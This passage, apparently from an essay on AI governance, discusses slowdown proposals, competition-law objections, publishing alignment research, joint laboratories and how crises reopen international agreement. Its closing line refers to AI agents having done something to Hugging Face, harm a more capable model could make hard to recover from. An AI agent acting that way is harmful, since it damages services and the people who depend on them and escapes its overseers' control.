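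A slowdown is not a sharing arrangement, but evaluators working inside a laboratory might notice unpublished results. They would need permission to discuss them. According to Infobae, three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on the pace of its research but couldn't publish what they saw.

Critics suspect the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, who founded a smaller company, Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms should set safety standards for the world. David Sacks argues that the leading companies can slow down whenever they like, and that when they ask the government to intervene they are really asking for protection from competition. Olson would expect this behaviour from a small group. Amodei replies that companies need at least an exemption from competition law, because regulators could treat a joint slowdown as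 collusion. Open publication of alignment methods is less vulnerable to this criticism, since small companies would get the methods free.

Trump at first rejected the appeal for a slowdown. He wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that only China would win if the Americans slowed down. But before the end of September, he had agreed to the AI dialogue with Xi and announced the voluntary safety accord with six companies. Though he had not accepted a slowdown, his position was less fixed than it had sounded.

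Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. But under Olson's theory, a large majority with a mild preference often loses to a few companies with a strong one. This could change from January if Democrats in the new Congress carry out their promised investigations of AI companies and bring the issue to voters' attention.

### What governments could still agree on

The Korea Times suggests a path that starts with independent testing and pledges between laboratories, and leads to binding rules with an international body to enforce them. The early steps look feasible. The allied institutes already exchange testing methods, and Washington and Beijing have both said they are willing to do the same with each other. An agreement to do so in 2027 wouldn't need a treaty or Senate consent.

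Congress would have to pass a statute to require American companies to publish their alignment research. It could build on a bill already in the House, but it would have to make the bill's exceptions for trade secrets and risk-prevention mechanisms much narrower. For secret government work, the most Congress seems likely to accept soon is disclosure to a small body with security clearances. Foreign governments would benefit only if Congress also allowed that body to release some results to them.

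Countries could still set up a joint laboratory if they start without the United States and China. They could open it under interim agreements, as Intelsat's founders did, and settle the permanent terms later, but opening it would probably still take about three years. A treaty requiring both superpowers to disclose their best alignment work looks out of reach before 2030 unless their leaders come to see the danger differently.

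### What a crisis could reopen

A serious AI accident might bring about such a change. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive or international politics is in crisis. Both were true in 1945. But support for international control was shallow, and the American government had given up hope of it by the middle of 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima.

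In the earlier illustration, the opportunity to agree closed for good. Suppose instead that it still closes with a probability of 20% a year, but can reopen with a probability of 10% a year. The probability that it is open after three years is then 56% instead of 51%, and after five years 45% instead of 33%. The hope that a crisis will reopen the opportunity therefore does little to justify a short delay, and matters more to governments that have already missed it.

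Governments can act quickly after an accident if they already have a text to work from. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days. By 27 October a treaty was in force that required countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross a border. The IAEA had published guidelines on the subject a year before the explosion, which gave the negotiators a starting point. But even after a disaster on that scale, the treaty left governments free to decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

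The kind of crisis also matters. An accident that hurts several countries gives them a common problem, while a theft gives them a reason to hide things, as the discovery of a Soviet spy ring did in 1946. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that someone would steal it. After such a theft, few politicians would vote to publish anything about AI.

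Supporters of a sharing arrangement could prepare for an accident by drafting a text now and testing parts of it among friendly governments. But they can't count on a useful warning. Christiano thinks that if a much more capable model did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, people might struggle to recover.
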